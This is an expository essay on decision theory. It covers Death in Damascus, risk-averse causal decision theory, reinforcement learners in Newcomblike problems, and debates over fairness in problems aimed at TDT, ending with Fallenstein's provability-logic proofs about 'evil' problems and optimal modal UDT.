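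Lu also argues that even if Death has this ability, people favour the coin because they confuse two situations. In his first example, a footballer takes a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of his shot at the last moment but leave him with a small scar. He should use it, and CDT implies the same, because the goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction. In the second example, the goalkeeper saves just as many penalties, but he makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu hopes readers will agree that the gadget would now only give the kicker a scar, and he thinks Death is like this goalkeeper.

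In the example, however, kickers who don't use the gadget score 1% of the time. Kickers who use it score half the time, because the goalkeeper's prediction can't take account of a direction the gadget picks at random afterwards. This may seem wrong because nobody believes a goalkeeper with his eyes shut could save 99% of penalties. Lu anticipates the point and says that Death's powers are no easier to believe. That is a reason to distrust our intuitions about both cases, but not to think the gadget is useless.

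Lu concedes that CDT agents will fare badly if the problem is genuine and they can't randomise for themselves. He compares them to the victims of a demon who punishes anyone who deliberates as a causal decision theorist, which would hardly refute the theory. But unlike the demon's problem, Ahmed's is not identity-based, because a CDT agent who bought the coin on a whim would have the same chance as anyone else.

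### Aversion to risk

A different defence starts from a case that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2019. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has put $100 in box B if he predicted that she would take A, $100 in box A if he predicted B, and $50 in each box if he predicted the envelope. Spencer and Wells think that she should take the envelope. Under CDT she should not, because the boxes hold $100 between them, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more.

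Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that a cautious CDT agent can take the envelope. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which starts with the worst outcome of an option and gives less weight than usual to the chance of doing better. In his example, the agent squares that chance. If she thinks it 50% likely that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% likely that he predicted each box, an ordinary CDT agent with the same beliefs values each box at $50, but the cautious agent values it at $31.25 and prefers the envelope.

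This does not work for Ahmed's coin, as Solomon points out, although Joyce had claimed that the two cases are equivalent. Unlike the envelope, the coin is risky. If Death is equally likely to be in each city, all three options give the agent a one-half probability of survival. Squaring that gives one quarter, so each option is worth $250,000. Solomon leaves out the price of the coin, so on his account the agent should be indifferent among the three. With the price included, the coin is worth $249,999, so a cautious CDT agent still refuses it. Solomon also assumes that Death can't predict that she will use the coin, but this doesn't change the calculation.

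Solomon defends the indifference by considering how the coin changes the agent's objective chance of dying. If she goes to Aleppo, that chance is already either 1 or 0, depending on where Death is. Tossing the coin makes it one half, which is better if it was 1 and worse if it was 0. Solomon thinks these are equally likely, so she has no reason to prefer the coin. But in Ahmed's version, an agent who goes straight to a city always meets Death there, so her chance of dying was 1 every time. The two cases are equally likely only if she ignores the evidence her choice gives her about Death's location, which Ahmed's example was meant to make hard to accept. Solomon grants that some readers may still think the case is a problem for CDT.

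### Agents that learn from their payoffs

All of these agents reason from a description of the problem. An agent could also learn from experience if it played many times for money instead of its life. In Ahmed's problem, it would find that neither city ever pays and that the coin pays about half the time, so an agent that kept count would learn to buy the coin. The problem is harder when the predictor knows the probability of each act but not which one the agent will take.

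Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this situation in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The programs they study estimate the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. A program's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes its actions. In a "Newcomblike" environment, the reward depends on the policy as well as on the action. Their example is a self-driving car. On a day when it happens to drive cautiously, it has fewer accidents. But if other drivers learn that it is always cautious, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer.

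In one version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the program's policy but not which city the program will draw. If the program stays in Damascus with probability p, it survives with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest, at one half, when p is one half, so the best policy is to choose either city at random with equal probability.

Their main theorem is that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. The theorem assumes that the program comes to take whatever action it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the program settled on a policy that sometimes took a worse action, its estimates would eventually rank another action higher and it would switch to that action, which contradicts its having settled.

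Whether it is good for the program to settle only on ratifiable policies depends on the problem. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque one 10 or nothing, and the probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that the program takes only that box. Whatever the policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. That earns 5 each time, while always taking only the opaque box would earn 10. The program therefore can't settle on the best policy, however long it learns.

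Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change continuously with the policy, meaning that a tiny change in the odds never makes the rewards jump. But a program may never reach that policy. A common design called ε-greedy usually takes the action it thinks best and tries another a small and shrinking share of the time. It can't settle in Death in Damascus, because it never gives the two cities equal odds. When it favours one city 99% of the time, Death usually waits there, and the program survives in about 2% of rounds. The other city then starts to look better, and eventually the program switches to it.

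Softmax, another common design, is more likely to choose actions that look better, and this preference strengthens over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of nothing, and escaping him pays 10. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They varied how quickly the preference strengthened, running at least 20,000 trials at each of many speeds, and the program reliably found this policy when the speed was low enough.

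Even slow learning does not always work. They constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and only one ratifiable policy, choosing each action a third of the time. Whenever the program gets close to that policy, what it learns pushes it away, and they prove that, under certain conditions on how it learns, its policy almost surely never settles. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as much as a win adds and the opponent plays with the same odds as the program. They could not prove it, but in their experiments ε-greedy programs kept switching between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the one before.

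The share of rounds in which a program takes each action sometimes settles even when its policy doesn't. For programs that almost always take their current favourite, Bell and colleagues prove that the actions with a lasting share must give equal rewards when taken every time. Both cities meet this condition, since always going to either one gives no reward. A program could therefore spend half its time in each city and still meet Death in nearly every round, because he can tell which city it currently favours. A program that tossed a fair coin each round would visit the cities just as often but survive half the time.

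One way around these failures is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with a program that judges each policy by its worst outcome among the possibilities it cannot assign odds to. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. One-boxing is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the program took one box in those cases and both boxes otherwise. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They say the same approach is optimal in Death in Damascus but report no results for that problem.

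## Problems aimed at one theory, 1978 to 2012

Death treats all travellers alike, whichever decision theory they follow. Causal decision theorists have long complained that Newcomb's predictor instead pays people for being irrational. If they are right, two-boxers lose for the same sort of reason that Ann lost when someone put the money wherever procedure X would not lead her to look.

### Whether Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality

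Gibbard and Harper made this complaint in the 1978 paper that introduced Death in Damascus. They imagined a critic asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Both kinds of agent want to be millionaires and only the one-boxers usually manage it, so the critic concludes that one-boxing is rational. Gibbard and Harper concluded instead that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays generously for irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. The critic's question is now best known from the title of a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Lewis, a two-boxer, answered that the riches were reserved for the irrational and that he never had the option of taking a million.

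Joyce (1999) defends two-boxing in a dialogue, arguing that one-boxers get better options. Rachel, who takes both boxes, admits to Irene, who takes one, that she wishes she were Irene's type, but only for the options that type gets. Yudkowsky (2010) replies in *Timeless Decision Theory* that Rachel needs only to be someone who takes one box, not to share Irene's genes or way of thinking.

A problem that punishes rational choice as such is hard to make sense of if taken literally. Suppose a judge puts $100 in Left if taking Left would be irrational, and in Right if it would not, and the agent knows this. If taking Left is irrational, the money is in Left, so taking it is sensible. If taking Left is not irrational, the money is in Right, so taking Left is a mistake. Graham Priest argued in *Rational Dilemmas* (2002) that reason can make incompatible demands on an agent, and someone who agrees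 with him could say that this agent faces such a dilemma. Alternatively, the judge's instructions may be impossible to carry out. He needs a definite procedure to consult before he can fill the boxes, and once he has one, the paradox disappears. The case is then a targeted problem like Ann's, and it remains an open question whether the procedure he punishes is rational.

### The judge who prefers alphabetical order

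Yudkowsky wanted to distinguish this kind of punishment from Newcomb's problem. He imagines a superintelligence that offers a parent box A, containing $1,000, and box B, containing $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she chooses the box that comes first alphabetically. The superintelligence reads her thoughts and requires the alphabet to be her actual reason, so taking A to save the child does not count. A human parent might well be unable to comply, but a computer program that could rewrite itself could add an exception to its code for this one choice. In a milder version, box A holds $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor believes that the agent will choose alphabetically.

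Agents who choose alphabetically do better in these cases than agents who weigh consequences, who would even want to become alphabetical choosers for the occasion. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent when she wishes she had a different decision procedure, and he thinks this is often a sign that something is wrong with her current one. But he doesn't think the alphabet case shows that alphabetical choice is more rational, since the judge is prejudiced in its favour. So an agent's losses count against her only if the problem was fair.

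His test for prejudice is whether all agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, whatever procedure led them to it. He calls problems that pass decision-determined. A long record of results cannot prove that a problem passes. In his example, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. The outcome seems to depend only on the choice, but it also depends on which of two genetic types a person has. By chance, everyone who took B was of the first type. Someone of the second type would have been ill for only a day with B.

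The test therefore applies to the rule that fixes the payoffs. At every step, the only fact about the agent that the rule may use is what she decides at some point in the problem. Newcomb's problem passes because its rule uses only her decision, first when the predictor fills the opaque box and again when she takes her boxes. Nozick's original version fails because he added in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to decide by tossing a coin. Without that footnote, the predictor rewards one-boxing however the agent arrived at it, and calling this a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational.

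A causal decision theorist could ask for a stricter test, under which the rule may refer only to what the agent has already done. Yudkowsky calls problems that pass it action-determined, and he agrees that nobody can beat a CDT agent on them. But he thinks people predict each other's behaviour too often for decision theory to leave out cases that depend on prediction. In an example he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a selfish man stranded in the desert promises a driver a reward for taking him home. The man cannot lie convincingly, and the driver sees that he would not pay once he was safe, so she leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue would cost the driver $20, the reward is $100, and she cares only about the money, not about whether the man is rational.

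Yudkowsky then describes Gloria, an agent built for decision-determined problems. She knows the problem's rule, calculates the payoff of each decision and makes the one with the highest payoff. Since the rule offers every agent the same payoffs, he argues, no agent can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems. He designed TDT to make the same choice as Gloria whenever it fully knows the rule. If his argument is sound, no agent can systematically do better than TDT on a fair problem whose rule TDT fully knows.

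### Omega simulates somebody else

In 2012 a contributor called drnickbone published *Problematic Problems for TDT* on LessWrong, a discussion site where people were working on TDT. The problems involve a predictor called Omega that always tells the truth.

The first problem, Discrimination, serves as a contrast. Box A holds $1,000. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise holds $1,000,000. Everyone should take both boxes, which gives a TDT agent $1,000 and anyone else $1,001,000. drnickbone calls this identity-based problem clearly unfair.

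In Problem 1, Omega announces that before the agent came in, it simulated an agent running TDT facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

| | TDT's output is one box | TDT's output is both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

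The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but whether box B holds the $1,000,000 depends on what TDT would do, not on what the agent in the room would do. A TDT agent reasons that the simulated agent followed the same procedure and reached the same decision. If she takes both boxes, so did the simulation, and she gets $1,000. So she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes as usual and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can work out that the simulated TDT agent took one box, so her own choice gives her no new evidence about box B, and she takes both as well. TDT still takes one box if box A holds $999,999, in which case the other agents get almost twice as much.

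Problem 2 has ten boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take only one. Omega ran many simulations of a TDT agent facing the problem and put the money in the box she was least likely to take. If several boxes tied for least likely, it chose the one with the lowest number. Her probabilities of taking each box add up to 1, so the smallest cannot be more than one tenth. The TDT agent's best plan is to give each box an equal chance. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes in box 1, and she finds it 10% of the time, for an average of $100,000. Any other agent can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and get the $1,000,000. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT agent would win only one time in a thousand, and the others would still always win.

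The problem depends on the tie-breaking rule. If Omega broke ties at random, it would respond to the TDT agent's even odds by putting the money in a random box, and nobody would have more than a 10% chance of finding it. One person in the thread suggested that Omega should estimate the odds from repeated runs, so that it could not recognise an exact tie. But Omega could examine the simulated agent's code and see that the odds were equal, or treat them as equal if a billion runs showed no significant difference.

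In a follow-up post on 25 May 2012, drnickbone found a way for TDT to do better. Every TDT agent has a favourite number, either 1 or 2, which depends on her own code, and she always takes that box. If the simulated agent's favourite is 1, boxes 2 to 10 tie for least likely to be chosen and the money goes in box 2. If it is 2, the money goes in box 1. A TDT agent who doesn't know whose code Omega simulated wins whenever her favourite differs from the simulated agent's, which is half the time. Other agents cannot do better, because they don't know the simulated agent's favourite either. The trick fails if Omega publishes the simulated code, because the agent with that code is then back to 10% and everyone else can work out where the money is.

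### Why the definition lets these problems through

Suppose that a TDT agent's hand slips and she makes the choice that other agents would make.

| Problem | TDT agent | Other agents who choose well | TDT agent whose hand slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Problem 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Problem 2 | $1,000,000 in 10% of cases | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

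In Discrimination the slip changes nothing, because TDT agents and other agents all take both boxes. In Problems 1 and 2 the slip earns her exactly what the others get. Anyone who takes both boxes in Problem 1 gets the same amount, as does anyone who takes box 1 in Problem 2. The payoff depends on somebody else's decision too, but the only fact about the agent herself that affects it is her choice. Both problems are therefore fair by the letter of Yudkowsky's definition.

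Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can beat Gloria fails on these problems. Let f(d, x) be the payoff to an agent who decides d when the simulated procedure outputs x. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the forecast always matches the choice, so every agent who chooses d gets f(d, d). In Problem 1, an agent who doesn't follow TDT can choose d freely while x stays at one box, so she can get f(both, one) = $1,001,000. A TDT agent's decision always equals x, so she can only get f(one, one) = $1,000,000 or f(both, both) = $1,000. Yudkowsky had assumed that Gloria could look up what each decision pays and then pick the best. But if Omega simulates Gloria's procedure, the payoffs depend on her answer. If she answers "one box", taking both pays more, and if she answers "both boxes", box B is empty, so neither answer gets her the $1,001,000 that other agents can win.

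Problem 1 doesn't work against every theory. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, the simulation takes both boxes, so box B is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. A commenter in the *Problematic Problems for TDT* thread pointed out that Problem 2 can be aimed at any theory. Followers of the theory Omega simulates would have at most a 10% chance of picking the right box, while an agent with a different theory and enough computing power could find it by running the same simulation. Another commenter compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent and computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A theorist could patch a theory so that it wins the problem aimed at it, but a new problem could then be aimed at the patched theory. This was only an analogy, but formal proofs came in 2014 and 2015.

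A commenter in the same thread proposed an unwinnable Problem 3, in which Omega simulates the agent who is about to choose between two boxes and puts $100 in the box that the simulation did not take. This is Ann and Ben's first problem again, and it treats everyone alike. As with Death, people disagreed about whether the agent could escape by choosing at random, since Omega might foresee the result. The commenter noted that the difficulty goes away if Omega simulates some other agent whom the chooser can also predict.

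### The near-copy and the missing information

Some commenters thought that Omega was still discriminating, only less openly. One imagined an agent called TDT-prime, identical to TDT except for an irrelevant detail that keeps Omega from recognising it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would take both boxes and win. Others answered that Omega does not try to recognise anyone, and that the result depends on whether TDT-prime can tell that its own decision is separate from the simulated one.

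This led to the example of two programs, Alice and Bob, which are identical except for a comment giving the program's name. A comment is a note for human readers that has no effect on what a program does. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice finds that the simulated code is her own, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Bob finds a difference, concludes that he is not the simulation, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. If both ignored the comment, both would get $1,000,000, so noticing it gains Bob $1,000 and leaves Alice's payoff unchanged.

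TDT agents could do worse in the prisoner's dilemma if they treat each other as strangers because of a comment. In that problem, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two TDT agents who know that they reason alike will cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice. If Bob treats Alice as a stranger, they may both defect, and TDT loses one of its main attractions. The person who proposed Alice and Bob answered that the two situations differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, each program faces a copy of itself with a different name in the comment, so both have the same evidence and should reach the same decision. Problem 1 gives them different evidence, because both are told that Omega simulated Alice, but the simulated Alice finds her own code and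 Bob finds somebody else's. After a long argument, the main objector agreed.

I think that answer is right, but it only helps Bob. Alice still gets $1,000 less than everyone else, and another version of the problem is aimed at Bob. Omega can also withhold the code and say only that it simulated some agent running TDT. Then no TDT agent can rule out that the code was her own, so they all take one box. It is also unclear how different two programs have to be for the answer to apply. One commenter suggested that a version of TDT that converts every sum into yen could still prove that it would choose as the simulation did. He added that a version that behaves oddly only near a walrus would presumably make the same choice too, if no walrus were nearby.

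A better objection is that TDT agents and other agents don't face the same problem. An agent who doesn't follow TDT knows that she is not the simulated agent. A TDT agent doesn't know this, because of what she is and not because of anything she decides. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor works by simulation, no agent of any kind can be sure that she is not the simulated one. The commenter who had first called Problem 1 fair by Yudkowsky's standard accepted the point and said that the definition had failed to capture this kind of unfairness. To capture it, a definition would have to compare the agent's procedure with the one that Omega ran, and the walrus shows how hard that might be. Yudkowsky and Soares tried a different repair in 2017.

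Another commenter defended TDT by counting the simulated agent's money too. If Omega pays both, the simulated and real TDT agents collect $2,000,000 between them, against $1,001,000 for a single CDT agent. In Problem 2, ten simulated agents and a real one would each have a 10% chance of $1,000,000, for an average total of $1,100,000. But Omega could end each simulation once the simulated agent has chosen. If a simulated TDT agent knew that she would never be paid, she would take one box for the sake of the real agent, who could then take both. They can't use this strategy, because neither can tell whether she is the simulated one.

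### Simulating either theory with equal chance

A variant from the follow-up discussion makes the complaint about discrimination harder to defend. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. As before, it fills box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so B is empty on heads and full on tails.

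TDT agent: ½ × $0 + ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000

CDT agent: ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000

The CDT agent is ahead by $1,000. (A comment in the thread mistakenly gives her average as $500,500.) Omega treats the two theories identically, since each has the same chance of supplying the simulated agent, yet TDT still comes second. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, the simulated agent would always take both and box B would always be empty. TDT and CDT agents would then all get $1,000, which is $499,000 less than TDT agents average by taking only box B.

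| | CDT takes one box | CDT takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TDT takes one box | Both get $1,000,000 | TDT $500,000, CDT $501,000 |
| TDT takes both boxes | TDT $501,000, CDT $500,000 | Both get $1,000 |

A theory's own followers average $499,000 more if it recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends, so by this measure CDT is the theory that errs. One commenter said that CDT makes a stupid mistake here, but that the mistake costs CDT less than it costs TDT. CDT agents come out ahead because they benefit when the simulated TDT agent takes only one box, while everyone loses when the simulated CDT agent takes both.

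The coin can be biased. If Omega simulates a TDT agent with probability q and a CDT agent otherwise, TDT agents average q × $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. One box is better for them whenever q is above 0.1%, which includes Problem 1, where q is 1. In all those cases, CDT agents average exactly $1,000 more than TDT agents.

drnickbone considered having TDT agents take both boxes out of rivalry, so that CDT could never finish ahead and TDT would eventually spread at its expense. An agent who cared enough about that could have a reason to do it. But she would be giving up $499,000 in the coin variant, or $999,000 in Problem 1, to deprive someone else of a lead of $1,000. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that the policy couldn't always succeed anyway, because Omega can always put the money where a given agent won't look.

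### Whether TDT made a mistake

A causal decision theorist will say that the TDT agent in Problem 1 threw away $1,000, since box B was already full when she walked in. A defender of TDT will reply that if TDT had recommended taking both boxes, B would have been empty. This repeats the argument about Newcomb's problem, but drnickbone notes that TDT's supporters now sound like the two-boxers they used to criticise, because they say that Omega seems to be giving more to people with an inferior theory.

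The two complaints are not equally good, though. If CDT recommended one box in Newcomb's problem, its followers would get $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000. If TDT recommended both boxes in Problem 1, its followers would get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist can accept both facts, because they only concern what Omega would do if a theory gave different advice. She will deny that an agent in the room is choosing what her theory advises. But she can't say that TDT's followers lose Problem 1 because TDT could have given them better advice.

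TDT does worse by Yudkowsky's own standard. Suppose a TDT agent expects to meet Omega tomorrow and can change her decision procedure tonight. If Omega will simulate the original TDT whatever she does, she gains $1,000 by switching to CDT, so she wishes she had a different procedure. She is then reflectively inconsistent on a decision-determined problem, which is Yudkowsky's objection to CDT. A defender of TDT can reply that if the simulated agent could also switch, she would do so and take both boxes, and everyone would get $1,000. But this reply fails if Omega's simulation starts too late for the simulated agent to switch.

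Winning on one problem doesn't show that a theory is better. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the winnings of EDT's followers in Newcomb's problem do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise. CDT's win in Problem 1 does not generalise either. Its followers finish $1,000 ahead of TDT's there, but $999,000 behind them in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

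## Proof that every theory loses some fair problem, 2014 to 2015

drnickbone's puzzles were stories, and the argument about them turned on what a theory, a problem and fairness are. Between November 2014 and January 2015 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave each of these a mathematical definition. With the definitions in place, Fallenstein proved that every theory loses some fair problem that a much simpler theory wins. Fallenstein also proved that for every fair problem some version of updateless decision theory (UDT) does as well as any agent can. The two results sound as if they contradict each other.

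### Agents and problems that refer to each other

Newcomb's problem can be written as a computer program that runs the agent's program once to determine what goes in the opaque box, runs it again to see which boxes the agent takes, and works out the payoff. If the agent tried to decide by running the problem's program, each would keep running the other and neither would finish. So instead of running the problem's program, the agent has to look for proofs of what it will output.

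Fallenstein used the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They are enough because any statement about what a program does can be coded as a statement about numbers. PA proves a statement if the statement follows from these axioms. I assume, as Fallenstein does, that PA proves nothing false. Even so, PA cannot prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed in 1931.

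Provability logic is a shorthand for reasoning about what PA proves. It adds a box to the usual "not", "and" and "if", so that □X means "PA proves X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates the field to the early 1970s and notes that the box has an unproblematic meaning, unlike the similar symbols for necessity and knowledge. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a formula is provable in this logic exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. Short formulas can therefore stand in for long programs.

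In this notation, an agent with two options is a pair of statements, "the agent takes option 1" and "the agent takes option 2", of which exactly one is true. The outcomes are also a list of statements of which exactly one is true, ordered from best to worst. A decision problem P(a) is a list of outcomes with a blank, a, for the agent. A decision theory T(u) is an agent with a blank, u, for the outcomes. The agent's choice may appear directly in the problem, but the outcomes may appear in the theory only inside a box, which means through what PA proves about them.

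Substituting the theory and the problem into each other gives a circular definition, because the choice depends on the outcome and the outcome depends on the choice. Some circular definitions have no solution, such as a statement that is true if and only if it is false, and others have more than one, such as a statement that is true if and only if it is true. But if a statement refers to itself only inside boxes, which mean "it is provable that", the fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. So every theory of this kind makes one definite choice in every problem.

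Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Fallenstein, had already used this method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems equally consistent for both to defect. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that if PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true", PA proves X itself. PA proves that conditional when X is "both FairBots cooperate", so it proves that they cooperate, and they do.

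### Extensional problems

A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same option get the same outcome. Fallenstein wrote this as:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

The first bracket means that agents a and b take the same option, and the second means that the problem gives them the same outcome. If provability logic proves the whole formula, the problem is provably extensional. Any problem in which the agent never appears inside a box is provably extensional. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor passes both this test and Yudkowsky's test for fairness, while an identity-based problem fails both.

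A problem can also be unfair even if the predictor doesn't check which decision theory the agent uses. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. One agent always takes one box. Another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes if it isn't. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box. But PA can't prove that the second agent will, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The first agent finds $1,000,000 and the second finds nothing. The definition of fairness excludes this problem because the agents behave the same way but get different payoffs, only because one agent's behavior is harder to prove.

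### Building the evil problem

Fallenstein called the problems aimed at one theory "evil". To build one for a theory T, start with a rule F that compares two choices, a and b, and pays as follows:

best outcome if not (a ↔ b)

second-best outcome if a ↔ b

The place of b should go to whatever T does in the finished problem, but the problem isn't finished until b is filled in. The fixed-point theorem gets round this. Put the same unknown choice B in both places and require B to be what T chooses when it faces that:

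B ↔ T(F(B, B))

Since T refers to the outcomes only inside boxes, there is such a B. Now keep B in the second place and open the first to any agent:

P(a) = F(a, B)

When T faces P, its choice goes in the blank. If that choice is B, the problem T faces is F(B, B), and B was defined as what T chooses there. The solution is unique, so T's choice in P is B. It matches, so T gets the second-best outcome. An agent that takes any other option gets the best outcome.

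P mentions the visiting agent only when comparing its action with B, outside any provability operator, so P is provably extensional. The check on T happens once, when the problem is set up, and its result is then as fixed as the number of boxes. If the best outcome is $100 and the second best is nothing, this is the problem that Ann lost and Ben won. Even a theory that does no reasoning can beat T, because always taking some particular option other than B gets the best outcome.

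The construction works for any T that fits the definition, provided there are at least two options and two outcomes. drnickbone's Problem 1 could not be aimed at CDT, as we saw, but this one needs nothing from its target except a definite answer. (Skalse's later problem with two boxes has the same design.)

### One loss from stubbornness and one from lack of proof

The theorem covers very bad theories as well as good ones, but they lose in different ways. Suppose first that T is the theory "always take option 1". Then B is option 1, and the evil problem pays $100 for option 2 and nothing for option 1. The theory loses because it ignores payoffs, and an agent following it would lose even if told which option had the money.

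A more interesting target is modal UDT, a version of UDT that Vladimir Slepnev had formulated in provability logic. It starts with the best outcome and goes through its options in order, taking the first one for which there is a proof in PA that "if I take this option, I get this outcome". If no option has such a proof, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes option 1.

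In the evil problem designed against this agent, the agent cannot get the best outcome, and PA proves this. So in PA, "if I take option 1, I get the best outcome" is equivalent to "I don't take option 1". If PA proved that, the agent would find the proof and take option 1, and PA would have proved something false. The same argument applies to option 2. The agent therefore finds no proof that either option gives the best outcome, and looks for a proof that one gives the second best. PA proves that option 1 does, so the agent takes option 1, even though the money is with option 2.

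PA cannot prove that the agent takes option 1. If it could, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take option 2, and so, trivially, that if the agent takes option 2, it gets the best outcome. The agent would find that proof and take option 2. So PA cannot determine which option the agent takes, or which option has the $100. If we add the true axiom that PA does not prove itself inconsistent, we can prove that the original agent takes option 1. A modal UDT agent that uses PA with this axiom can then prove that option 2 has the $100, so it takes option 2.

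| Agent | Problem aimed at "always take option 1" | Problem aimed at modal UDT with PA |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes option 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Always takes option 2 | $100 | $100 |
| Modal UDT with PA | $100 | $0 |
| Modal UDT with PA and the extra axiom | $100 | $100 |

The two problems have the same payoff for each option and differ only in how hard those payoffs are to prove. Modal UDT wins the problem aimed at the stubborn theory, while the stubborn theory loses both.

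### An optimal version of UDT for each problem

No agent that acts on its proofs as modal UDT does can prove which option has the higher payoff in its own evil problem. The payoffs are still facts, and Fallenstein's second theorem concerns an agent that has those facts as axioms.

A provably extensional problem assigns one outcome to each option, whichever agent takes it. Fallenstein wrote this assignment as a finite list of true statements, one per option, such as "an agent that always takes option 1 gets outcome 2". If φ is this list and modal UDT searches for proofs in PA with φ added, then by the theorem the agent gets the best outcome that any option leads to.

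The list describes only agents that always take the same option, but extensionality lets the UDT agent apply it to its own choice. If an agent that always takes option 2 gets the best outcome, so does any other agent that takes option 2, and PA can prove this because the problem is provably extensional. So the UDT agent can prove "if I take option 2, I get the best outcome", and its search will stop there if it hasn't stopped already.

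The last step is to show that the search doesn't stop too early on a misleading proof. Suppose the agent proved that some earlier option led to a better outcome than any option really gives. It would take that option. Since PA and φ are both true, what it proved would also be true, so the agent would get an outcome that no option gives, which is impossible. The agent might stop at an earlier option that leads to an equally good outcome, but it loses nothing by doing so.

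Fallenstein had proved an earlier version with Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, for agents that search only proofs up to a given length. That version is closer to something a computer could run, because modal UDT depends on whether any proof exists at all, which no program can determine in every case.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that a strong enough statement of consistency is always sufficient, so the axioms don't need to be written specially for each problem. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, modal UDT is optimal from some point in this sequence onward.

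### Why both results hold

The statements differ in the order of two phrases.

- For every theory, there is a fair problem on which it is not optimal.
- For every fair problem, there is a version of modal UDT that is optimal.

For any given problem, we can go up the ladder until the axioms are strong enough to solve it, but no step solves every problem, just as every whole number has a larger one but none is larger than all the others. For each step, Fallenstein's construction gives a problem that this version of UDT loses and a higher one wins. The agent with the stronger axioms is a different theory with an evil problem of its own.

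The positive theorem shows only that suitable axioms exist. Somebody still has to know which ones to add, and in the first version of the proof the added axioms are simply the table of payoffs. An agent that has to choose its axioms before it learns which problem it will face gets no guarantee. Barasz and colleagues had found a similar limit with a series of opponents called WaitFairBot, each of which takes stronger axioms to understand than the one before. For any modal agent that defects against an opponent that always defects, there is a point in the series beyond which it never reaches mutual cooperation.

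The word "provably" is also necessary. Fallenstein described a problem in which option 2 always gives a middling outcome. Option 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take option 1, in which case it gives the worst. PA proves nothing false, so all agents that take option 1 get the same reward, the best one, but provability logic can't prove that their rewards are the same.

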